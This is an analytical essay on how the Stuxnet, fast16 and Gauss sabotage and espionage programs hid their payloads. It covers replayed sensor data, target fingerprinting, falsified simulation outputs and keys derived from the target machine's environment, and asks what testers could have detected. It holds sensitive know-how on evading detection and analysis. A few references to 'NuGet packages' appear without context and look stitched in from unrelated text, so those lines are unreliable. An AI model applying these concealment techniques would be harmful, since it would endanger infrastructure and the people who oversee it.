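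This replay went further than the one for the S7-315. The S7-315 attack, on the converters, stopped the controller's own program and gave false values to the computer that displayed them. The S7-417 attack, on the valves, gave false values to the controller's own program, so any automatic response to high pressure would have relied on pressures recorded before the attack. Langner (2011), a German specialist in the security of industrial control systems, called the S7-315 code "a piece of cake" by comparison and thought the S7-417 attack challenged digital safety in general. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. Langner attributes most of that cost to the attack on gas pressure, which he thinks the attackers had to test on a working cascade with real uranium hexafluoride. The sabotage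 program fast16 instead misled its victims by altering simulations.

The 21-second recording had to repeat several hundred times to cover an attack of over two hours, but real pressure readings fluctuate. A program that searched the plant's logs for exact repeats could have detected the replay, even if its developers knew nothing about Stuxnet, provided the logs kept a reading for every second.

### What happened on computers that did not match

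In July 2010, Symantec began monitoring traffic to the servers from which Stuxnet could fetch updates. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries. The count leaves out computers with no route to the Internet, which probably included the ones that mattered most to the attackers. Kaspersky's *The Real Story of Stuxnet* reports at least 14 infected industrial sites in Iran.

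Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it also added the time and some details of the machine to its own file, so each copy carried a record of the infections that led to it. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. One version infected its first computer only 12 hours after it was compiled.

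Stuxnet changed nothing on an S7-315 controller that did not match the fingerprint. The Windows computer next to it still had hidden files, an extra driver and a replaced library, and Stuxnet kept infecting USB drives and project files. Its developers limited the spread by making it delete itself from a USB drive after the third infection and by giving it a stop date of 24 June 2012.

Stuxnet was less selective with the S7-417. According to Symantec's final dossier, when someone updated the program on any such controller from an infected computer, the 2010 version copied the valve attack onto it and altered two configuration blocks, but never started the attack. The dossier contradicts this elsewhere, stating that Stuxnet never deliberately copies the code to a controller. If the plant used a data block with the same number as one of Stuxnet's, the worm could have overwritten three bytes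 of it. A factory unrelated to uranium could therefore, in principle, have had a fault, although Symantec describes no actual case.

### Crashing computers in Iran

*The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011) is an interview with Sergey Ulasen, who worked at the Belarusian company VirusBlokAda in 2010. A customer in Iran had reported that computers were crashing to the Windows blue error screen and rebooting for no apparent reason. Ulasen first suspected a wrong setting or a conflict between two programs. He changed his mind when he learned that many other computers on the customer's network had the same problem, including some with a freshly installed copy of Windows. *The Lessons of Stuxnet* (Kushner, 2013) also describes machines that rebooted over and over.

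Ulasen spent a Saturday on the phone with his contact in Iran but made no progress. On the Monday he gained remote access to an infected machine, and his team found the hidden files. The drivers had valid digital signatures from well-known hardware companies, and the team concluded that someone had stolen the certificates. Ulasen says that Microsoft and Realtek, whose signature was on the drivers, did not respond properly when he contacted them, so VirusBlokAda published its findings. Symantec dates the report to 17 June 2010.

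The crashes came from the carrier, the Windows part of Stuxnet. Ulasen does not explain what caused them, but they occurred on ordinary office machines and had nothing to do with centrifuges. He describes Stuxnet as expertly made apart from the crashes. The customer would have had no reason to call if the carrier had been as stable as the rest.

The history of the earlier version supports this. Stuxnet 0.5 spread only through Step 7 project files and exploited no Windows flaws. It was in circulation by November 2007, and no published account describes anyone noticing it on a victim's computer. Later versions spread much more aggressively. The attackers compiled the first of these in June 2009, and in March 2010 they added an exploit that let Stuxnet start from a USB drive as soon as a user viewed its contents. VirusBlokAda reported the worm three months later. The attackers probably accepted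 the risk of discovery because controllers at a well-guarded plant are not on the Internet, and a worm that spreads widely is more likely to reach a USB drive that someone carries in.

### Working out what the numbers meant

In June 2010, VirusBlokAda knew how Stuxnet hid and spread, but not what it was for. Ulasen credits Frank Boldewin with first connecting it to Siemens control software. According to Symantec's 2010 blog post about its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, the company's analysts started work on 13 July. By 6 August they could report that Stuxnet changed the code on controllers and hid the changes.

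They then had to read the controller code, which Stuxnet carried inside the replacement library as at least 70 compiled pieces. By the end of September, O Murchu and his colleagues had converted all of it into readable instructions and knew every number the fingerprint tested for, but they still did not know what the instructions would do in the real world. A controller's program writes values to numbered outputs, and O Murchu's slides point out that nobody can tell what a value does without knowing what is connected to the output. At the conference, the Symantec team infected a controller that ran an air pump and changed what the pump did to a balloon, but they used eight lines of their own code, not Stuxnet's.

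The November version of the dossier still lists the meaning of 7050 and 9500 as unknown. Symantec had asked the public for help, and a Dutch Profibus expert replied with tips that led the analysts to the two makers of frequency converters. The analysts could then understand the rest of the S7-315 code, which counted reports of motor speeds and sent values that changed those speeds. They reached this point about four months after Symantec had started, and about six weeks after they could read every instruction.

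Symantec announced in November 2010 that it could describe the purpose of all of Stuxnet's code, but the S7-417 part was still unexplained. Langner described that part's false input data on 15 November, the sequence and timing of its attack on 8 December, and its connection with centrifuges on 27 December. On 30 January 2011 he showed that tables in the code matched the arrangement of centrifuges in Iran's IR-1 cascades. Symantec's dossier of February 2011 contains many of the same results, and Langner complained that it did not credit him.

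The match with Natanz is strong evidence about Stuxnet's target. A table of 15 stage sizes that add up to 164 is unlikely to fit another plant by accident, and the labels in Stuxnet 0.5 use module numbers that also appear in public descriptions of Natanz. The evidence about damage is weaker. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, bases its argument on the unusual number of centrifuges that broke over a fairly short period. IR-1 centrifuges often break, but the institute judged that this was more than normal failures would explain, and that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) calls the outcome unclear because no information is available on how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

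Like the staff who used Tinley's spreadsheets, the operators had little reason to suspect sabotage when a machine known to be unreliable broke down again.

### Was the valve attack switched off?

Analysts disagreed about whether the S7-417 code in the 2010 versions could run. In its November 2010 dossier, Symantec reported that an error at a critical point should keep the code from being installed properly, and suggested that Stuxnet's developers had either not finished it or disabled part of it. By February 2011, Symantec had concluded that the code was unfinished. The library lacked a function that Stuxnet needed to build data block 8061, which the attack needed to select the valves to operate.

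Langner found it implausible that the attackers had disabled such elaborate code. He thought the missing data block might belong to the plant's own program, so Stuxnet would find it on the controller and not need to build it, and he cited a Siemens result in support. He had found few errors in about 12,000 lines of code and thought none of them would stop the attack. He attributed the unused parts to ready-made tools that the attackers had built on. He also had laboratory evidence that Stuxnet's library searched controllers for block 8063, one of its own blocks, which would make little sense if the attack code had never been on any controller. He said nobody knew whether the attack had run at Natanz.

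Part of this became clear with Stuxnet 0.5, which contains the function missing from the later versions. The function builds block 8061 from the valve labels in the Step 7 project. Symantec was therefore right that the block did not belong to the plant's own program and that the 2010 versions lacked an essential part. But the attack was not unfinished, because a complete version had existed since 2007 at the latest. Symantec's guess of November 2010, that the authors might have disabled the attack after disappointing results, fits better than calling it unfinished, as Symantec did in February.

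Langner's laboratory evidence is harder to dismiss. The search for block 8063 may be left over from the older version, or it may have helped the newer library recognise controllers that Stuxnet 0.5 had already infected. Stuxnet 0.5 stopped spreading on 4 July 2009, but McDonald and colleagues give no date on which an infected controller would have stopped attacking. They take the change of method as a sign that the valve attack did not fully meet the attackers' goals, but say they don't know whether it succeeded. The attackers may have switched for other reasons, such as changes at the plant.

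### What a test could have shown

Someone submitted a copy of Stuxnet 0.5 to a public malware-scanning service on 15 November 2007. According to *The Stuxnet Virus*, nobody understood its purpose at the time. Symantec published its analysis of the file more than five years later. The code was available throughout, but a scanning service receives a great many files, and nobody had a reason to spend months on this one.

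An ordinary Windows sandbox would have shown that the worm was malicious by recording new drivers, hidden files, copies on USB drives and attempts to contact a server, but it would not have recorded any sabotage. Symantec's *Exploring Stuxnet's PLC Infection Process* (September 2010) warns that watching Stuxnet on a test system can be misleading, because most of its interesting behaviour will not occur there. A tester may immediately see Stuxnet try to read data block 890, but that block is Stuxnet's own and does not exist on an uninfected controller, so it does not help identify the target.

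Even a laboratory that connected a real S7-315 controller with the right Profibus card would also have needed a configuration listing at least 33 of the right converters. It would not have needed to buy the converters, because at this stage Stuxnet read only the configuration. But a tester who had not read the code would have had to guess the device type, which is identified by a four-digit hexadecimal number. Only two of the 65,536 possible values work. Testing all of them one at a time, for 15 minutes each, would take almost two years, assuming the tester already knew that the type and number of Profibus devices mattered.

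With the right configuration, Stuxnet would have infected the controller within 15 minutes. The tester would then have had to imitate converter reports of speeds between 807 and 1,210 Hz for 13 days. Setting the clock forward would expose the date triggers in the NuGet packages, but it would probably not shorten the 13 days, because Stuxnet's code counts reports and accepts only 60 a minute.

Symantec got all these values by reading the code, without guessing. To understand them, analysts also needed someone who knew Profibus and, for the valves, public information about the layout of Natanz. Once they knew what the values meant, they could have imitated the plant in a laboratory and watched the attack happen.

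Staff at a plant whose controllers did not match would have seen only the carrier. Their computers might have crashed, as the customer's in Iran did, but Stuxnet would never have affected the motors or valves. Checking the controllers would have turned up nothing except inactive blocks on some S7-417s, so staff could reasonably have concluded that Stuxnet was a minor IT problem.

At a plant that did match, the screens were unreliable, but other measurements were not. A speed sensor on a motor, or a recorder attached to the Profibus cable, would have picked up the commands for 1,410 Hz and 2 Hz if it was running at the time. Engineers could also have found the added code on a controller before any attack by checking from an uninfected computer. On an infected computer, Stuxnet's library supplied a clean copy of the program, which even a formal checking tool would have approved. Symantec says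 that an infected controller is easy to recognise from a clean computer, because the main block begins with instructions that the plant's engineers did not write. An engineer with a clean laptop and an old copy of the program could have compared that copy with the controller's code in minutes, but would first have had to suspect the controller.

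## fast16 and the simulations it altered

Unlike Stuxnet, which sabotaged machinery, fast16 is a Windows sabotage program that made engineering simulations produce wrong numbers. The parts of fast16 carry compilation dates from June to August 2005. SentinelOne, an American security company, first described it publicly in *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (April 2026). The payload ran only in one unusual kind of simulation, so an engineer who modelled a car crash with the same software on the same infected computer would have got correct results.

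### A worm that carried a driver

The carrier was svcmgmt.exe, a file that looked like an ordinary Windows service. It contained encrypted instructions in Lua, a small scripting language, as well as the payload, a driver called fast16.sys. A driver runs as part of the operating system and has far more access to the computer than a normal program.

The carrier copied itself to other computers through Windows file sharing, started itself there, and paused before looking for more. According to SentinelOne, it relied on default or weak administrator passwords. Symantec's *Fast16* (May 2026) adds that the carrier impersonated the logged-in user and copied itself only to addresses on the local network. Unlike Stuxnet's later versions, fast16 therefore stayed inside the network where someone had put it.

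The driver started with the computer and sat between the disk and the programs that read from it. When Windows loaded a program file, the driver could change the instructions on their way into memory without altering the file on the disk. Reinstalling the simulation software would therefore not have helped, and an engineer who checked the file from a clean computer would have found nothing wrong.

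### Six conditions

Before fast16 changed a result, the following conditions had to hold, in this order:

1. **No listed security product.** The carrier searched the Windows registry, where programs keep their settings, for traces of 18 security products, most of them firewalls. If it found one, it did not install itself, unless its operators had switched this check off.
2. **A program built with Intel's compiler.** A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a file that the computer can run. After the Windows desktop had started, the driver looked at each file whose name ended in .EXE and continued only if it found text beginning with "Intel" at a place where Intel's compiler often left such text.
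3. **Matching code.** The driver compared the program's instructions with 101 short patterns and altered the program where it found a match. Some patterns counted only if the driver had already found others.
4. **A high-explosive model.** From this point on, the checks took place inside the simulation program, in code that the driver had inserted. The user of such a program chooses a mathematical model for how each material's pressure depends on its density. The inserted code continued only for a few of these models, nearly all of them for high explosives.
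5. **A fivefold increase.** Some quantity in the simulation had to reach five times its starting value. Symantec does not identify the quantity.
6. **A density above 30 grams per cubic centimetre.**

The third condition matched particular versions of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate events such as crashes and explosions. Symantec sorted the 101 patterns into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of one of the two programs, and says some patterns may also belong to other software.

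The last condition excluded almost everyone who was left. Uranium has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimetre at normal pressure, and osmium, the densest metal, is below 23. Symantec says uranium reaches 30 only when explosives compress it in a nuclear weapon. A mining engineer simulating a blast in rock could have met the fourth condition and perhaps the fifth, but never the sixth. The Institute for Science and International Security worked with Symantec on the analysis. Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2026) reprints the Institute's view that the check for explosives only narrowed the search, and that the real target was a material far denser than the metals that commercial users of these programs commonly study.

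One of the three tampering methods that Symantec found had simpler checks. It did nothing the first and sixteenth times the simulation reached the altered code. Otherwise, it acted if an input value was between 30 and 65. Symantec's description of this method does not mention an explosive model or a fivefold increase.

### What a tester could have seen

While the payload was dormant, an administrator who knew nothing about simulations could still have found traces of the carrier. It had added a service called SvcMgmt and a driver that turned off the Prefetcher, a Windows feature that speeds up the loading of programs. The carrier gave its files the same dates as genuine Windows files to make them less conspicuous. Symantec advises organisations that fear similar attacks to list the drivers on every computer regularly and flag any that are unsigned or unfamiliar. Someone at the laboratory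 could have done this in 2005 too, if they had known which drivers belonged there.

An analyst running the carrier in a sandbox would have seen it install itself and try to spread, which is enough to call it malicious, but might have seen less if the sandbox ran one of the 18 security products. To see the sabotage, the analyst would have needed an old version of Windows, one of about ten builds of expensive engineering software, and an input file for a simulation in which a very dense material reaches 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Moving the clock forward would not have triggered the sabotage. There was also no short list of values to try, whereas Stuxnet's device numbers had only four digits.

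Running the simulation software on its usual test problems, with and without fast16, would also have shown no difference. A difference would have appeared only if the test problems had included the secret weapons work or something close to it.

### A straight line from 30 to 60

In LS-DYNA, fast16 reduced the values for the stress inside the material, which Symantec takes to represent its pressure. It did not change them up to a density of 30. Above that, it multiplied them by a factor that fell linearly as density rose and would reach 1% at a density of 60. The code used 60 only to calculate the slope, so the simulation did not have to reach that density.

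The factor falls by 99 percentage points over 30 units of density, or 3.3 points per unit. The program therefore reported 96.7% of the true value at a density of 31 and 90.1% (100 − 3 × 3.3) at 33, so a graph of the results would have bent away from the true curve gradually.

The AUTODYN versions worked the same way but with different slopes. The table's first two columns come from Symantec's analysis, and the other two are calculated from them with the same arithmetic.

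| Program | The line falls from 100% at 30 to | Share of the true value left at 33 | Density at which 5% is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 1% at 60 | 90% | 31.5 |
| AUTODYN | 42% at 60 | 94% | 32.6 |
| AUTODYN | 10% at 40 | 73% | 30.6 |
| AUTODYN | 10% at 47 | 84% | 30.9 |
| AUTODYN | 8% at 48 | 85% | 31.0 |

The line may have varied somewhat between simulations. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis on a security researcher's blog, also found a region that the code left untouched, a straight line and then a constant level. But according to this analysis, the code calculated the boundaries of these regions from the highest value so far in that simulation and kept them fixed.

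The third method was cruder. As soon as its conditions held, it cut the output to 10% and kept it there.

Symantec tested the LS-DYNA sabotage by modelling compression to a density of 33, and the altered program showed more compression than the correct one. This makes sense because a simulation calculates each step from the one before, and a material with less internal pressure resists squeezing less. But Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), an article by the journalist Kim Zetter based on interviews with two Symantec researchers and others, describes engineers seeing a pressure that is too low and concluding that their design has failed. Both could have happened in the same run, with pressure looking too low and density too high. Symantec's written analysis does not settle whether users would have seen a false success, a false failure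 or merely odd numbers.

### Checking on a second computer

SentinelOne points out that rerunning a doubtful simulation on a separate machine would foil the sabotage. But in a laboratory where all the computers shared a network, the carrier would probably have installed the same driver on both machines. Both would then have produced the same wrong answer, because the error depended only on values inside the simulation. By contrast, repeating a run can expose the NuGet packages' crashes because those are random.

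The agreement would then have been very weak evidence that the results were correct. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the first computer is giving wrong results. If faults on different computers are independent, two faulty machines will almost never produce the same wrong number, so agreement reduces the 10% to nearly zero. If a fault on the first machine has a 90% chance of also being on the second, agreement reduces the 10% only to about 9%.

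Repeating a simulation on a second computer would sometimes have given a different answer. The second computer would have stayed clean if it had never been on the network, or if it had a listed firewall and the operators had not overridden the check. Even on an infected machine, a version of LS-DYNA that matched none of the patterns would have given the right result. daily.dev's *Researchers find sabotage malware that may predate Stuxnet* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register, says that fast16 ran only on Windows XP computers with a single-core processor. If that is right, a newer dual-core machine or one that did not run Windows would also have been a good check.

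Even then, the engineer would have had no particular reason to suspect sabotage when the two computers gave different results. Different processors and program versions often produce slightly different results, and a wrong setting can explain larger differences.

An engineer could have made a better check without a second machine by taking one density from the results, calculating the pressure by hand from the model's published equation, and comparing it with the pressure the program reported. fast16 altered the model's output but not the published equations, so at a density of 33 in LS-DYNA the two pressures should have differed by about 10%. This check takes more work than rerunning the simulation, and people rarely do it with software that thousands of others use without complaint.

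The other independent check is a physical experiment. According to Zetter, David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, believes that Iran's weapons research continued on a small scale after 2003, using only computer simulations. If he is right and Iran was the target, there were no new experiments to contradict the software.

### Did the users notice?

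Symantec's figures contradict the early claim in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the Chinese security company Antiy, that the changes often lay beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit. A loss of 10% changes the first or second digit, and the cruder method removed nine-tenths of the value at once. In WIRED's *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026), the security researcher Costin Raiu makes the weaker claim that the sabotage would probably be very difficult to notice.

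Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. The reduction stayed within 5% up to a density of 31.5 with the LS-DYNA line, but only up to about 30.6 with the steepest AUTODYN line. At a density of 33, it was between 6% and 27%, depending on the version. Whether that looked strange would have depended on what the engineers expected. A poor design also produces a curve that is too low, and they were running the simulations because they did not yet know whether the design was good.

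Symantec thinks that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because fast16 changed single output values but not the other values that should agree with them. It also cites two pieces of evidence from the code, which it calls anecdotal, that users may have noticed a problem. First, a group of patterns for an older version of the simulation software seems to have been added after a group for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the users saw odd results, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, and that the attackers then added support for the old one. Second, the code covers up to ten versions, which suggests that the users changed versions fairly often.

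The evidence about the older version is suggestive but weak. It depends on the groups in the driver being in the order the developers wrote them. Even if they are, the attackers may simply have obtained a copy of the older version late, or a second team may have kept using that version because the team's input files worked in it. The number of versions is even weaker evidence, since customers of such software install updates anyway and the ten builds are spread over two products.

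If the users did go back to the older version, for a while they could have detected the tampering by running the same input in both versions. On an infected computer, the older version would have given correct results until the attackers extended fast16 to cover it, so the two answers would have differed. The users would naturally have blamed a bug in the newer version. Siemens staff made a similar mistake with Tinley's spreadsheets. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that people in 2005 still mostly trusted computers. He also said the order of the groups suggests that the attackers kept adding versions according to what the engineers were using. To do that, the attackers would have needed a continuing source of information inside the target.

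### From a leaked list to the two target programs

The name fast16 became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool listed driver names that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, to help them avoid clashing with other hackers. The comment next to fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". The leak did not include fast16 itself.

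Someone uploaded a copy of the carrier to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with many anti-virus products. The Register's report dates the upload to 2016, according to daily.dev, while Zetter dates it to October 2017. Zetter suggests that the uploader may have been someone from the Shadow Brokers, which is possible on either date, but an outsider reacting to the leak could not have uploaded it in 2016. SentinelOne says that the file was there for nearly a decade and that, even in 2026, only one anti-virus engine flagged it, with limited confidence.

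Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, now at SentinelOne, found fast16 in 2019 while looking for the earliest spying program with an engine for running Lua scripts, a feature of several of the most advanced ones. Lua leaves recognisable bytes in a compiled file, so he could search collections of old malware for them. One of the files he found, svcmgmt.exe, contained a file path from its developers' computer that ended in "fast16.pdb", which connected it to the leaked list.

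Researchers did not find out what the driver did for another seven years. WIRED reports that most researchers who looked at it took it for a rootkit, a program that hides other malware. Guerrero-Saade's colleague Vitaly Kamluk began analysing the driver in early 2026 to compare his skill with that of AI tools. Five leading tools also classified it as a rootkit. Zetter, however, reports that the two researchers used AI to work out the code's purpose.

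Kamluk noticed that one inserted block did arithmetic, scaling the values in three lists of numbers, which a rootkit has no reason to do. To learn whose numbers they were, SentinelOne turned the driver's patterns into search rules and ran them on a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. They pointed to three candidates:

- LS-DYNA 970, a version of the crash and explosion software.
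- PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings.
- MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water.

The file dates were already evidence against PKPM as a target. The LS-DYNA file was built in October 2003 and the MOHID file in 2002, but every dated PKPM file that SentinelOne lists is newer than the driver, with dates from December 2005 to 2014. The attackers cannot have worked from those files, although earlier versions may have contained the same code.

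In the same weeks, Reversemode's author could describe the line, the plateau and the fivefold threshold, but not the physical process. He saw the numbers 60, 48 and 19 in the driver's settings but didn't know their unit. Symantec's analysis in May interpreted them as densities, and 19 is close to the density of ordinary uranium. The three lists are probably the stresses in three directions that Symantec describes. As with Stuxnet's device numbers, the analysts could read the values before they knew what they represented, and they needed help from specialists. Symantec thanks Albright's institute for its expertise.

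### What the code proves about origin and target

Anyone with the driver can check in its code which programs fast16 altered and under what conditions. A developer can fake a compilation date, but the code supports this one, since the driver does not run on Windows 7 or later and the matching version of LS-DYNA dates from 2003. The explosive models and the densities support the inference that the target was a simulation of uranium in a nuclear weapon. The inference is strong because it is hard to think of another use for that combination.

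The origin of fast16 is less certain. The NSA's list shows that the agency knew of the program by 2017 and told its operators to leave it alone. SentinelOne's researchers conclude that the United States or an ally probably made it. This is the most natural reading, but the list does not name the program's author. SentinelOne also found old Unix-style version labels in the code and takes them as a sign that the engineers had a government or military background. This evidence is much weaker, because many Unix programmers worked elsewhere.

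No published account identifies a computer on which fast16 altered a result. Zetter treats its presence on the NSA's list as evidence that someone used it. Its developers also repeatedly added to it to cover new software versions, which fits actual use better than a prototype.

Evidence that Iranian scientists used LS-DYNA and AUTODYN supports the view that Iran was the target, and Albright also cites the timing, the access that the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. However, one study that researchers cite for the use of LS-DYNA in Iran appeared only in 2018. A 2007 US intelligence assessment held that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, before the date of the driver, while Israeli and German agencies believed that the work had resumed in 2005. Zetter writes that nuclear experts are "certain" of the target, but Albright, whom she quotes, says he cannot exclude North Korea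 or possibly Syria. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) stated as fact on 30 April that someone had used fast16 against Iran years before Stuxnet, although SentinelOne was still asking for help in identifying the target program.

The phrase "years before Stuxnet" also needs qualification. The five years in SentinelOne's title run from 2005 to 2010, when Stuxnet became public, but Stuxnet 0.5 was in circulation by November 2007, a little over two years after the date in fast16's carrier. Zetter also reports that Stuxnet's developers registered Internet addresses for it in November 2005. Antiy makes the same objection. It praises the technical work but accuses SentinelOne of timing the publication to support American psychological warfare in the Middle East, which is irrelevant to what the driver does.

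## Gauss and the payload that only its target can decrypt

Gauss is a Windows espionage program that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, made public in August 2012. Its developers encrypted a payload in one of its modules with an environment key, which depends on the target machine. Kaspersky worked out exactly how Gauss tries to decrypt the payload, but still could not read it or say what it does. Analysts of Stuxnet and fast16, by contrast, could read the numbers in the code long before they understood them.

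### A spying program with a locked module

The unencrypted parts of Gauss stole browser cookies, passwords, details of the infected computer, and logins for several Lebanese banks, Citibank and PayPal. Kaspersky's *Gauss*, a set of questions and answers published with the discovery, dates the start of the operation to August or September 2011. The company had recorded more than 2,500 infected machines since late May 2012, most of them in Lebanon, and thought the total might be in the tens of thousands.

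Kaspersky's analysts found Gauss while studying Flame, an earlier spying program, for the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. One module resembled part of Flame but had infected computers in different countries. The analysts paid it little attention at first because many anti-virus products already detected it. Later they found related modules, some of which those products had missed, and by July 2012 they had confirmed that Gauss shared code with Flame. Gauss's control servers went offline that month, before Kaspersky could watch a live infection, so the company's account of what Gauss stole comes entirely from reading the code.

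Gauss also copied a module to USB sticks, using the same Windows flaw as Stuxnet. The module saved details of each computer in a hidden file on the stick, and deleted itself from the stick after running 30 times. This module contains the locked payload. Its developers named it Godel, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

### From folder names to a key

Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes how Godel searches for its key. Godel collects the entries in PATH, a Windows setting that lists folders in which the system looks for programs. It also collects the names of folders in Program Files, where Windows normally installs software, but only if the first character comes after the letter z in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. This excludes every name that begins with a digit or an English letter.

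Godel joins these names in pairs, adds a salt (a fixed 16-byte string stored in the module) to each pair, and hashes the result with MD5. MD5 is a one-way hash function, which quickly turns any text into a number of fixed length. Even a tiny change to the text gives an unrelated number. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the number, so an analyst has to guess texts and hash each one.

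Godel hashes the result again 10,000 times and compares the final hash with one stored in its code. If no pair matches, it does not decrypt the payload. If a pair matches, Godel adds a second salt to it, repeats the hashing, and turns the new result into a key for RC4, an encryption method. After decrypting a section, it continues only if it finds a fixed marker. It does this for three sections, with a different key for each, and then runs the decrypted code.

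The second salt keeps the key out of the file. If both calculations used the same salt, anyone could get the key from the stored number. With separate salts, the stored number can only be used to check whether a guess is correct.

The search takes little time on a victim's computer. A machine with 30 PATH entries and one qualifying folder has 31 names, which make 961 pairs. A commenter on *On Gauss* (2012), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, measured about five milliseconds for 10,000 hashes on his own PC. At that rate, testing all the pairs would take about five seconds. On a computer that is not the target, someone monitoring the payload would see at most a short burst of arithmetic.

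### What the code gives away

Kaspersky concluded from the folder check that the attackers were looking for a specific program whose name is written in a script such as Arabic or Hebrew, or starts with a symbol such as "~". This is a reasonable guess, since most victims were in Lebanon and others in Israel and Palestine. But the check would also accept a name in Russian or Chinese, or a French name starting with É. The payload's target may also have little to do with the computers that Gauss spied on.

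Kaspersky judged the encrypted part big enough for sabotage code like Stuxnet's, but the same space could hold another spying tool. The reason for the encryption is also uncertain, and two proposed explanations could both be true. Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) quotes Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, who thought it hid a weapon that its makers wanted to keep from spreading out of control. Green suggests in *On Gauss* that the makers had learned from Stuxnet, whose targets researchers had identified by reading its code.

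Stuxnet's code contains the device numbers 7050 and 9500, so an analyst could copy them into a test configuration. Gauss contains only a hash of the names it needs, so nobody can read the trigger value from the code. To find the names, the comparison-solving tool by Brumley and colleagues would have to reverse MD5 thousands of times.

An analyst also cannot unlock Gauss's payload by skipping the comparison. Editing the imaginary payroll program to ignore the date would release its payload at once. Removing the comparison from Gauss would make it decrypt the payload with a key computed from the wrong names, which produces meaningless bytes. An analyst who has found the payload therefore still cannot read it without the right names.

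Kaspersky published the salts and stored numbers from four samples of the module, and they all differ. Different salts would produce different stored numbers even if all four samples targeted the same machine, so the code does not show whether Gauss had one target or several. Boldizsár Bencsáth, of the Laboratory of Cryptography and Systems Security in Budapest, told Dark Reading that different victims might also have received different payloads.

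### Clueless agents

Cryptographers had described a payload encrypted for one target 14 years before Bencsáth called the idea novel. In *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, Riordan and Schneier (1998) wanted to protect programs that travel through other people's computers, where the owner can read the whole program and feed it any input, including false data. They proposed a program that could not decrypt its instructions until it found the right data in its environment.

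In their main example, Alice wants to know whether anyone has patented a "smoke detector with snooze alarm", without revealing the idea to the owner of the patent database. Her program carries a hash of the phrase and instructions encrypted with a key made from the same phrase. It hashes every five-word sequence in the database. If a hash matches, the program decrypts its instructions, which tell it to report to Alice. The owner can read the program but learns the idea only if the database already contains it.

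Another example, described as "malicious", is a virus whose instructions are encrypted with a key made by hashing the name of one computer inside a company's network. On each network it reaches, the virus hashes the names of the local machines until one gives the right key. Someone who captures the virus elsewhere can't read the instructions without knowing which company it targets.

Riordan and Schneier also describe the main weakness, the dictionary attack, in which an analyst tries every likely value. A date would be easy to find this way because there are so few to try. They therefore propose that time triggers use a server that releases a new secret at each moment, so the key does not exist outside the server until the chosen time.

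For machine names, they suggest combining several names that occur together only at the target. A network of 1,000 computers has a billion ordered triples of names, which an ordinary PC can hash in minutes. An analyst starting from a worldwide list of ten million names has 10^21 triples to try. Gauss uses pairs in the same way on a smaller scale, so a victim's computer has perhaps a thousand pairs to test, while an analyst with a million candidate names has a trillion.

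They also suggest nesting, where decrypting one part reveals another that needs a different key. Quarkslab's *Bradley hash and decrypt Gauss* describes an earlier virus, Bradley, that works this way. Gauss seems simpler, because the same pair of names decrypts all three sections. The sections may contain further checks, but nobody can know without decrypting them. Cryptographers have since proposed neural-network backdoors that hide their cues with related mathematics.

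### A billion guesses in 34 minutes

The 10,000 rounds of hashing make each guess slower, but they would not have stopped an analyst with a good list of names. At the end of 2012, Jens Steube, who wrote the password-recovery program hashcat, released a program for guessing Gauss's key. According to Kaspersky's *Hashcat’s GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012), it tested 489,000 pairs a second on one AMD Radeon HD 7970 graphics card. Testing a billion pairs, which takes 10^13 hashes, would therefore take about 34 minutes. Kaspersky said the card was more than 30 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would need at least 17 hours.

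The table shows how long the same card would take to try a list of 10,000 likely PATH entries, pairing each one with every folder name in a larger set. Arabic has 28 letters.

| Folder names to try | Pairs | Time on one 2012 card |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 known names | 10^9 | 34 minutes |
| Every two-word name from a 50,000-word dictionary | 2.5 × 10^13 | 1.6 years |
| Every string of 8 Arabic letters | 3.8 × 10^15 | 245 years |
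| Every string of 12 Arabic letters | 2.3 × 10^21 | 150 million years |

A thousand such cards would finish the second row in 14 hours and the third in three months, and newer cards are faster. A determined government could therefore find a short name, provided that the PATH entry was on the list. But a PATH entry can contain a user's name or a folder that exists on only one computer. Kaspersky's test example is the folder of a user called john. If the right entry is missing from the list, the search fails however long it runs. The analyst can't tell how close it came, because a guess with one wrong letter gives an unrelated hash.

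Kaspersky had already tried "millions of combinations" of known names when it asked the public for help in August 2012. Steube's program could have repeated ten million of those attempts in about 20 seconds. But the company had run out of good names to try, so a faster graphics card would not have solved its problem.

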